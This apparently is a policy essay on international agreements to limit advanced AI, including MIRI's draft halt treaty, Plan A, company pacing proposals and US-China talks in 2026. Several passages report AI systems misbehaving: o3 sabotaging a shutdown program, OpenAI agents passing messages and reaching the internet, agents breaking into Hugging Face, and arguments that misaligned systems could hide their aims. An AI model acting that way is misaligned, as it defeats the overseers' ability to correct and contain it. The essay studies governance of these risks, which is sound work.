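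MIRI prefers to keep deterrence but move the red line much earlier. States would object to the manufacture of advanced chips, or to the concentration of computing power that frontier training needs, before anyone had built a dangerous system. Rivals can observe factories and clusters more easily than the progress of automated research, and they would have more time to respond. Some of the benefits of advanced AI would be lost or delayed. The limit would also apply to careful developers, so it could prevent an accident in a project that no rival would have considered dangerous.

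## Agreements that limit the signatories themselves

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants deterrence to begin with the chips, has also drafted a treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China stop developing more capable general AI and stop everyone else from doing so, possibly for decades. They fear that a misaligned superintelligence could cause human extinction no matter who built it, so their draft would bar every country from having one.

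*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention to propose a moratorium on dangerous AI development. MIRI's later version has fifteen articles with a commentary on each, which is enough detail to show the strengths and weaknesses of such an agreement.

### A halt led by two countries

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. At first it would have two members, the United States and China, and it could act only if both agreed. A technical body under the council would keep the records, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the rules. Its head could tighten a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

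Scher and colleagues give the two countries this role because no agreement would work without them and together they could press almost everyone else to join. Like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the arrangement has two classes of member, but its privileged class gets more votes and is still bound by the limits. Those limits depend on how many computing operations a developer uses to train a model.

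| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | The developer submits its code and data in advance and uses only approved methods; American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ of further training on a model that already exists | Prohibited |

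During a monitored training run, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it shows worrying abilities or behavior. This rule targets misalignment directly because it applies no matter how trustworthy the developer is. Scher and colleagues would rather limit abilities, but they limit training operations because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They deliberately set the prohibition threshold below the number of operations leading developers had already used. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

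### Chips and research

To enforce the limits, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power or memory than sixteen H100 chips (which together cost about $500,000 in 2025) and move it to a declared facility. Owners would keep their chips and could go on running existing models. Inspectors would check what the chips were doing by measuring their power use, watching them with tamper-proof cameras, and rerunning some of the declared computations. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training a model needs much faster connections than running one. Chips that inspectors could not check would have to stay switched off.

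Sixteen chips is a practical cutoff. Scher and colleagues estimate that a cluster that size would take about a week to reach the lower limit of 10²² operations and two years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴. Few hobbyists own that many chips, and smaller clusters are very hard to find.

But the cutoff only works if training methods stop improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that would take sixteen unmonitored chips two years to train today could take them nine days four years from now. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research into better AI chips and training across scattered small clusters. Work on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease or discovering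 drugs, could continue.

Inspectors would check compliance with the research ban by interviewing scientists, tracking where they work, and placing auditors in organizations that used to do AI research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 research staff, few enough to track. They also cite an American precedent, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even outside government.

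This is the most intrusive part of the draft and the hardest to verify. Spies can notice the chips and staff that a large project needs, but Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on an entirely new approach to AI without being noticed.

### Enforcement and the way out

Under MIRI's draft agreement, a member that suspects another of cheating can ask for a challenge inspection, and the suspected country must open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision. But that decision requires consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own facilities, which makes the draft weakest against the two countries whose cheating would matter most. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a suspected member no such veto.

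It partly makes up for this in other ways. Inspectors would already be working in the declared facilities. Both countries would receive everything the technical body learned and would go on spying on each other. Every member would have to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

If a country still went ahead, others could impose sanctions and then, as a last resort, sabotage its computers or bomb its data centers. A member could do this without the council's permission, though the council would review the action afterward, and the other members would promise not to treat it as aggression. Against a great power, the last resort is the same as under MAIM. The agreement would make that threat more predictable, because inspectors could clear up many false alarms and a limit on the number of computing operations is a clearer threshold than a "bid for dominance".

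To leave, a country would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, surrender or destroy its large computing clusters and chipmaking equipment. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to build a bomb, and Scher and colleagues want to make sure that a country can't use membership to prepare for an AI race.

The halt has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have been solving problems for years and agree on what works for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse exist, and a single, globally monitored project could proceed with caution. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

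### Three other designs

*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues at the campaign group ControlAI, also calls for action without waiting for a warning sign. It aims to prevent superintelligence for at least twenty years. Countries would ban AI systems that improve other AI systems or can break out of their environment, and would license large training runs. National regulators would check compliance at first, and an international commission would later set common limits on computing power. The ban on systems that can break out is unusual because it concerns what a system can do inside its developer's laboratory, where the incidents of 2026 began.

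The philosopher William MacAskill proposes waiting longer and asking for much less in *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* (2026), which Forethought published as unfinished work. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier development for one month once a panel of experts found that AI had begun to speed up technological progress dramatically. Any country that verifiably paused too, and did not steal models in the meantime, could send delegates to a convention to draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space and the protection of democracy.

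A month is very little time to negotiate treaties on so many subjects. MacAskill expects negotiators to do most of the drafting beforehand, as often happens with constitutions, and thinks the pause could be extended. He also assumes the leader is well over a month ahead and leaves open how anyone would verify that the others had paused.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published the most elaborate design for such an agreement in July 2026. Its *AI 2040* is a year-by-year story in which governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the story a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group does not think people can prevent superintelligence, only slow it down until the world is ready.

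In this "Plan A", an American president concludes in the late 2020s, after several alarming incidents, that the race is out of control and offers China a deal. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, both countries declare their computing power and stop all new training while they negotiate. Training then resumes under a capability limit that the two countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop again, once AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and use these systems under guard to work on alignment.

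In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a contributor speaking only for himself describes checks in which the two countries jointly control the supply of new chips and move existing ones into data centers that each side's auditors can inspect. The planners expect to find 98.5 percent of all chips. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarize, the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the initial cost of the monitoring hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars. He also wants any data center built after the deal to be destroyed if the deal collapses, because otherwise the race would resume with ten or a hundred times as much computing power.

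Plan A also requires AI companies to publish how they train their models, so that outsiders can spot dangerous practices. This conflicts with a regime against misuse, which tries to keep training methods secret. MIRI's draft forbids researchers to publish the most important ones. Kokotajlo, however, wants other companies and countries to catch up so that no small group controls the best AI. He relies on chip controls to keep the published methods from being dangerous. That protection would weaken every year as training became cheaper, and publication would probably make the cost fall faster.

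### The companies' pacing proposals

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the ability to slow development but did not propose a specific pace.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He outlined American legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A company that built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called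 the plan "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

The waiting period covers the time when a finished model is already in use inside the company, which rules on training and rules on release both miss. Two or three months would give staff a fair chance of noticing a problem like OpenAI's in July, which went undetected for eleven days. The wait would help less against a model that hid its aims. Kokotajlo argues that a capable misaligned system might hide its misalignment until hiding it no longer mattered. He also argues that alignment will take far longer than three months, because developers will have to stop and redo work several times on the way to superintelligence.

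Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit on November 30. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), laboratories would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If the model gives each successive fragment of a text the probability pᵢ, its perplexity is

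exp(−average of ln pᵢ).

A model that always gives the correct next fragment a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight options. A perfect predictor would score 1. Perplexity is useful to regulators because a company can forecast it before training starts. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) showed that prediction improves smoothly as developers add computing power, which makes the forecast possible.

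Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, nevertheless objected to this measure on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning. The last objection is the most worrying because a company that had reached the limit could still reward its model for completing tasks, which can make it much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI's agents were in that kind of training when they first began leaving one another messages and getting onto the internet.

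### What a compute threshold catches

Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders had usually guessed a higher number. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If Anthropic counts operations the way the law does, most of its 2026 models fall outside that definition.

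A threshold that misses some of the best models in the world is a poor basis for a treaty. MIRI's prohibition starts a hundred times lower, which leaves much more room for error. But a lower threshold also catches more harmless models, and it too becomes less effective as training methods improve. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls threefold a year, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only 10²⁴ after about four years. With the sixfold yearly improvement Ho and colleagues estimated, it would take about two and a half years.

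Kaplan wrote that better methods have contributed most to the growth in AI's abilities in recent years, though he still considers computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A treaty that only capped training runs would not restrict the main source of progress. But companies also need many chips to discover better methods, so limiting the chips available for experiments could slow that progress. As an early step, Kokotajlo suggests a limit that might require a company to use 80 percent of its computing power to serve customers and only 20 percent for research. Inspectors could check this by monitoring what the chips do, without having to decide which ideas are too dangerous to study.

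The technical body in MIRI's draft would test permitted models and lower the thresholds if the models turned out to be more capable than expected. This is sensible, but each test comes after someone has trained the model. Combining the two kinds of limit seems better than using either alone. A low limit on operations would determine who needs permission, and tests of ability and conduct would determine whether a project may continue.

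### From nonproliferation to limits on members

These agreements use much of the same machinery as a regime against misuse, but point it at the members.

| Tool | Use against outsiders | Use among members |
|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Show whether smugglers have diverted chips | Show whether a member has an undeclared cluster |
| Inspections | Confirm that the buyer still has its chips | Establish what the chips are computing, and let inspectors read training code |
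| Export controls | Deny chips to hostile groups and states | Reward countries for accepting the limits, since nonmembers get no chips |
| Limits on release | Keep the weights of dangerous models private | In MIRI's draft, also stop members from sharing better training methods |

The second and third columns require different equipment. A location check doesn't show whether a chip is serving customers or training a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues do not think remote monitoring is secure enough yet and estimate that strong versions of it are two to five years away, so people would have to monitor the chips on site at first.

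Other parts of such an agreement have no counterpart in nonproliferation, because a regime against outsiders doesn't need them. Members would have to cap their own training runs, let foreign officials or independent evaluators work inside their laboratories, and ban some research even for the most responsible company. Amodei's waiting period would govern how a company uses its own model on its own computers. Existing arms control offers few precedents for such limits, because missile inspectors never had to approve research ideas.

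Even the strictest design does not fully address the kind of incident that happened in 2026. MIRI's thresholds would have prohibited training models like those that broke into Hugging Face, but a company could still run its existing models for permitted purposes. The draft has no detailed rules for containing those models, such as a requirement to disconnect a hacking test from the internet. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running existing AI did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much. They warned that if this changed, a treaty would have to control the use of models as well as their training, which would be far more invasive. AI already does some AI research, so this may already be changing.

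### Does a halt also prevent misuse?

Scher and colleagues argue that a halt would also reduce misuse, unemployment and instability between countries, so people who don't fear AI takeover could still support it.

For abilities that no model has yet, they are right. If nobody trains an AI that can design a new kind of pathogen, no terrorist can steal it, download it or trick it into helping. The ban on research would also address Toner's main objection to nonproliferation, because the cost of matching a dangerous ability would stop falling, or at least fall more slowly. Defenders would have as long as the halt lasted to prepare, instead of a year or two.

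Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 existing models above their threshold by mid-2025. They accept that nobody can stop people from using the ones with released weights, and their draft agreement only forbids large amounts of further training. But removing a model's safeguards takes very little training. Training requires roughly six operations per weight for each fragment of text, so retraining a trillion-weight model on a million fragments takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a thousandth of the amount that anyone would have to report.

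Running the model would not attract attention either, because it fits on two eight-chip servers and the draft leaves up to sixteen chips unmonitored. A criminal gang could therefore keep using a model such as GLM-5.3 throughout the halt. The model might even become more capable, since Scher and colleagues expect that people may find new ways of prompting an old model that make it much better at some tasks.

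A halt would thus cap the danger from misuse at about its level on the day the halt began, and each month of delay in starting raises that level. Filters, identity checks, screening of DNA orders and better computer security would all remain necessary. The halt would also stop defenders from getting better models, so some of the strongest defensive tools might never be built. Still, nonproliferation without limits on its members would be worse than a halt without nonproliferation, because it would let the most dangerous new systems keep being developed, whereas a halt would leave criminals with models whose abilities people already know something about.

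### The case against AI arms control

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China would sign an agreement in order to break it. They expect that American courts would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They add that China is behind in the best models and the chips to run them, so slowing everyone down would help it catch up. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's record on arms control as cases where democracies kept their promises and often failed to respond when the other side did not.

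They also think verification is almost impossible. An inspector can count missiles, but the same AI model can go from writing a legal brief to helping with a hacking campaign within hours, with no change in the inventory. They want the United States to deny China and its allies chips, software, cloud access and expertise while advancing as quickly as possible itself.

Governments can cheat on such agreements, and the Soviet biological weapons program shows that they can hide tens of thousands of employees. How much a country could gain by cheating under MIRI's draft depends on the size of the cluster it hides. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find clusters of 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be difficult to find. A hundred hidden H100s would pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about four months, so small violations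 would be easy. But reaching 10²⁶ would take those chips about 32 years, and a country that wanted to do it in four months would have to hide 10,000. Inspections could therefore prevent a large breach even if they missed many small ones, as long as secret researchers did not find much better methods.

Inspectors also would not have to judge each use of a model, because the limits apply to training and the chips it requires. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford University, finds workable ways to check international AI agreements, but warns that rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons would face severe political difficulties. Dodge and Hochberg's plan also relies on counting chips, because a policy of denial requires knowing who has them. They cite the serious leaks in present controls as proof that a treaty could not work, but these leaks are at least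 as much a problem for their own plan, which would have to stop them without inspectors in China.

Rendall and colleagues support them on one point, observing that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. This makes a limit based on ability, like the one Altman and Brockman propose, harder to verify than a limit on chips or operations.

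The deeper disagreement is about whether AI, like other weapons, reliably strengthens whoever has it. If it does, a country that cheats will beat one that holds back. Kokotajlo replies that AI will be far more dangerous to its owner than nuclear weapons, which very rarely threaten the country that has them. He thinks AI systems built under current conditions would more likely than not turn on the people who made them. A government that believed this would have much less reason to cheat.

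Dodge and Hochberg themselves report evidence that supports him. In 79 of 100 test runs they describe, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a program meant to shut it down. It did so in seven of 100 runs even when the testers had told it to allow the shutdown. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that controlling the spread of advanced AI is incredibly important, but they do not explain why the United States would be safe from such systems if it built them first and as fast as it could. The estimates they cite for how long Western control over key technologies will last run from five to ten years, which suggests that denial would work for only a limited time.

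Their point about the American lead is harder to answer. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up that lead, and Astral Codex Ten predicts that China will accept Plan A partly because an enforced tie is better than losing. Whether the United States would do well to trade its lead for safety depends on how long the lead would have lasted and whether American companies would have used it to be careful. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

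### Power, lost benefits and time

An agreement that puts the world's chips in registered buildings and tracks scientists' jobs could help a dictator. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk but consider the alternative worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. To limit abuse, they propose defining inspectors' powers narrowly and sharing those powers among countries.

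That answer addresses relations between countries better than politics within them. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that Plan A overlooks how AI could strengthen China's Communist Party at home. American inspectors who verified that a Chinese data center was not training a forbidden model would have no authority to stop it from using a permitted one to watch dissidents. Friedman also doubts that an American president could simply impose the plan, because private companies own the laboratories and Congress and the courts would also have a say.

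Limiting AI development also means losing considerable benefits, and people will die of diseases that a more capable AI might have helped to cure. MIRI's draft keeps existing models available and encourages specialized medical research. Kokotajlo thinks that even AI frozen at its present level would change society over twenty years as much as the internet did. Plan A projects far greater benefits, including cures for many diseases in the 2030s, but these depend on the planners' forecasts of what expert-level AI could do.

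The two plans differ most over how long people can safely wait. Scher and colleagues want a halt that can last for decades, because nobody knows how hard alignment is and a government can always end a long halt early. Astral Codex Ten argues for finishing within a decade or two, because arms control agreements tend to collapse and better technology will make secret projects easier. It adds that advanced AI might help prevent other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

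Hidden chips also matter more as time passes. In Plan A's worst case, a country hides 1.5 percent of its chips from inspectors, giving its secret project about one sixty-seventh of the country's computing power. The planners calculate that this project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. But if its methods improved threefold each year, it could make up that 67-fold difference in less than four years. The planners' figure therefore assumes that a small secret team improves its methods much more slowly than the whole industry has, even though Plan A would publish everyone else's research. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

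A long agreement would also need a way to settle disagreements. The online critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that Plan A explains in detail how governments would see each other's computers but has no procedure for making decisions. The United States and China might disagree about when a system was safe enough to raise the ceiling. MIRI's draft does have a procedure, which keeps the existing limits in place whenever the two countries disagree about loosening them. This is the safer default, but it would let either country prolong the halt for reasons unrelated to safety.

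None of the designs has much political support yet. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They sketch a gradual path that begins with a hotline, shared information about risks and advance notice of large training runs. Plan A's planners give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. He supports it because he thinks every alternative is worse.

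## What the United States and China have agreed, and whether it can grow

The gradual plan that Scher and colleagues outlined in 2025 begins with a hotline and shared information about risks. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to keep talking about AI's risks and benefits. The agreement's Chinese text is three sentences long and does not limit what either country may build.

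### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese specialists, Zheng Lefeng writes that the talks achieved nothing substantial because the two sides saw the threats differently and American politics was changing. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks. The American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, instead wanted a specialized channel for managing risks.

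In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Official AI talks did not resume until 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that President Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue on AI between their governments when Trump visited Beijing in May. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent already expected the two countries to set up a "protocol" against misuse, which would keep advanced models from hackers and criminal groups, according to Dawat Media 24's *Beijing calls for deeper US–China cooperation on AI governance*.

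Trade negotiators now coordinate the AI talks. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, this is practical because the trade teams meet often and have a fairly stable channel, and they will probably steer the talks toward trade questions such as export controls.

In late August, a few weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' break-ins, Bessent previewed the next round at a G20 meeting in North Carolina. The Center for American Progress notes that his agenda reportedly included guardrails to keep powerful models from non-state actors. The United States also suggested that AI companies in both countries police themselves and share information to prevent cyberattacks. On September 8, Bessent ruled out a pause, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

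That same day, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by collecting their output. China called the accusation groundless. The talks went ahead anyway (Lim and Kok 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). On September 20, Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier responsible for the economy, in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

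Xi then made a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) puts AI seventh on its list of results. The two sides agreed to hold a regular dialogue, meet again in November, and open a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical, though the White House writes "super intelligence" where China writes "AI". Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not specifically about machines that far surpass people.

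On November 10 Bessent gave the fullest account so far of the dialogue's purpose. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of decisions. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

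Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the American rule against renting chips to Chinese companies abroad took effect. They talked for about an hour, with trade and Iran also on the agenda (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows how far apart they remained in public. But the next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that Bessent considered this one of the main achievements of the trip.

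Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained by November 28 how this understanding would work. The two governments also do not appear to have published any results from the AI exchange due in November. The presidents expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they will also have to decide what to do about a trade truce that expires on January 10.

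### What the agreements would restrict

| Item | Danger it addresses | Limit on the two countries' own AI | What the governments have not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| May: decision to hold a dialogue | Left open | None | An agenda |
| August: American proposal on non-state actors | Misuse | None | A text, or whether China accepts it |
| September: regular dialogue | "Risks and benefits" in general | None | Who takes part and what they discuss |
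| September: incident channel | Possibly both misuse and loss of control | None, though it could oblige a government to report on its own companies | What counts as an incident, and how soon a government must report it |
| November 10: exchange of testing practices | Possibly both | None, since each side may ignore what it hears | Which tests, and whether they cover unreleased models |
| November 19: humans in military decisions | Loss of control, and war by accident | On the use of AI by armed forces, but not on its development | What "involved" and "major" mean, and any means of checking |

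Only the American proposal from August is clearly about misuse. The others are vague enough to also cover loss of control, which is partly why both governments could accept them.

The incident channel looks the most useful. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told Lim and Kok that it could become the first US-China mechanism designed for AI crises. He thinks named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures would help each side establish the facts and the other's intentions early. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese power company, the Chinese government could mistake it for an attack by the US government. A quick, credible explanation might prevent retaliation, though the channel would not make the escape less likely.

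The plan's value depends on details that nobody has announced. Bessent spoke of incidents that could threaten national security, and a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, where agents copied private code from a company, might not have qualified. Lim and Kok also point out that the plan does not involve private companies, although they will usually be the first to know about an incident. OpenAI's staff, for example, knew about the posts on the German wiki weeks before the public did. If a company doesn't tell the government about an incident, the government can't report it.

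Earlier hotlines between the two countries have a mixed record. After American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, in what the United States said was an accident, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In a crisis, the officials who most need to talk may be waiting for permission from their superiors.

The military understanding is the only item that would restrain the two governments themselves. It addresses the gradual handover of military decisions to AI. But an officer who has thirty seconds to approve a list of targets still counts as "involved" in the decision, and inspectors could hardly determine how much thought the officer gave it. A laboratory could also comply fully with the understanding while training a system it could not control.

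### The proposed Manchester Compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to use the country's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction.

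Disclosure and independent checks would apply to the companies that build the most capable systems, which is more than the United States and China have agreed to. Both countries belong to the G20, which usually acts by consensus, and the compact is still a list of subjects, so either country could block it or insist on weaker wording. Burnham announced the compact eleven days after Trump, speaking in Shenzhen, rejected global regulation. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British AI law. Britain would therefore be asking other countries to accept independent checks that its own parliament had not yet written into such a law.

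### The case for cooperating against third parties

The Brookings essays describe in more detail what an agreement on misuse could contain. They come from a "Track II" dialogue (unofficial talks between experts) that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

Kyle Chan, an American participant, makes three proposals. The two countries could adopt common guidelines on which cyber, chemical and biological requests a model should refuse. Otherwise malicious users can look for the least restrictive model in either country, which Chan calls "safety arbitrage". The governments could also tell each other about people who have tried to misuse AI, including what they asked for, how the model answered and what they probably wanted. Finally, Chan recommends emergency hotlines, because a terrorist group could disguise an attack on one country as the work of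 the other.

Common guidelines would work fairly well for models that users can reach only through an account. They would do much less for open-weight models, the most capable of which are Chinese, because anyone who downloads one can remove its refusals. To close that gap, the two countries would have to agree on which models companies may release at all.

Sharing information about attackers is also risky because some may have ties to the government receiving it. The hackers behind the largely automated attack that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 had suspected links to the Chinese state. If an American agency told Beijing how it had caught such a group, it might help the next one avoid detection. The two governments could start with groups that neither would want to protect, such as a cult asking about pathogens.

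Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings supports Chan's ideas but doubts that they are enough. Work in biological laboratories and on computers doesn't need the large, distinctive sites that make other arms control easier. He suggests screening people who use advanced tools for making DNA and monitoring leading scientists' work more closely. He also cites AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's fear that a superintelligent AI could manipulate a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Screening DNA-tool users could stop that person whether the idea came from a terrorist or a machine, but it would only help against plans that need a human accomplice and a laboratory.

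The Chinese contributors also want cooperation. Qi Haotian would focus on specific dangers, such as AI-assisted attacks on hospitals and financial systems, and proceed in small, separate steps that build trust through practice. Zheng thinks the United States and China can't solve the problem alone, because attackers will use whichever system has the weakest rules. Zheng would start with "red lines" that both countries accept, then take them to the United Nations, which already has a scientific panel on AI and a forum on governing it.

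Zheng also explains that misuse is easier to negotiate about than most subjects because both countries can deny dangerous abilities to third parties without restraining their own development. Zheng says explicitly that the aim is not to constrain each other's AI. That is a good reason to expect an agreement, but the two governments would be making it on the understanding that it did not cover their own laboratories.

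### What China asks for

Around the time of Bessent's preview in August, China Central Television, the state broadcaster, published a post that observers widely read as Beijing's terms for the September talks. According to a translation cited by the Center for American Progress, the terms were that the two sides distinguish "a genuine security threat" from technological competition and that the United States prove that any rules bind its own companies. The broadcaster argued that before asking China to restrict releases, Washington should investigate companies such as Anthropic, publish how it identifies dangerous models, and subject the companies to outside audits.

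The Center for American Progress considers this second condition mostly met, because American state prosecutors are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and Illinois will require audits. That assessment is generous, since the audits do not start until 2028 and the federal rules for reviewing models are still secret.

Qi adds that agreements should prevent misuse without widening the technology gap between countries, and should help poorer states build their own capacity to manage AI. Lim and Kok write that Beijing has likewise objected to measures that would keep it from catching up. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua center that takes part in the Brookings dialogue, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

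These conditions would make a regime based on denying chips very hard for China to accept, but they leave more room for rules about laboratories. The state broadcaster's post raised the possibility of joint testing, and perhaps regulation, of abilities that could cause serious harm. In a speech in July, Xi called for AI to remain "always under human control". Chinese officials may mean different things by this, and may be more willing to demand audits of American companies than to accept them at home. Still, a demand that rules apply to the leading developers is closer to what preventing loss of control requires than a promise to keep models from terrorists.

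### Putting loss of control on the agenda

The Center for American Progress wanted the September talks to go beyond misuse. It argued that the two governments could do this without trusting each other, as long as both understood how dangerous it would be for either to lose control of an advanced system. The Chinese Communist Party cares above all about staying in power, and an AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. Party leaders probably believe that they control their own laboratories and worry more about an American company rushing out a model to satisfy investors. If so, they have a selfish reason to ask how the United States controls its companies.

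The think tank proposed five results for September:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns
- an agreed definition of a genuine security threat, narrow at first, that would justify slowing development
- a working group on the pace of development, with a date for its next meeting
- a joint declaration that research on alignment and control belongs in public, and a commitment by both countries to publish theirs
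- a statement by both presidents about misalignment and loss of control

The September agreement established the channel and set a date for further talks. The texts both governments published do not define a security threat or mention the pace of development, alignment research or loss of control.

The proposal on research deserves more attention than it got. Rendall and colleagues also favor sharing safety methods, and the Center for American Progress thinks the United States might benefit from publishing them even if China published nothing, since Chinese developers could build them into the open models that people everywhere download. Publishing them also requires no inspectors. The main difficulty is deciding which methods only make a system safer, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful as a product and as a weapon.

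The think tank suggested that American officials explain the danger by opening the talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in and letting the Chinese side ask questions. It quotes Toner, who calls the incident the most visceral evidence yet of what losing control could look like and believes that openness about such incidents is "a huge way to influence China".

### Whether misuse is a first step

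The Center for American Progress thinks Bessent's August agenda might have been an indirect way to approach loss of control. A more general argument for starting with misuse is that both powers want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and criminals, and their officials will build channels and technical tools as they work on this together. Later, when the two countries are more worried or trust each other more, they can use these to check on their own laboratories.

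Nuclear history offers some support. On July 1, 1968, the day the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, President Johnson announced that the United States and the Soviet Union would discuss limits on their own missiles. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the talks, but in 1972 they produced the first such limits. The two sides might well have agreed to these limits without the treaty, though, and they verified them mostly with satellites they had built to spy on each other, rather than with tools that came from cooperation against the spread of nuclear weapons. The limits applied to missile launchers, so both sides could keep adding warheads.

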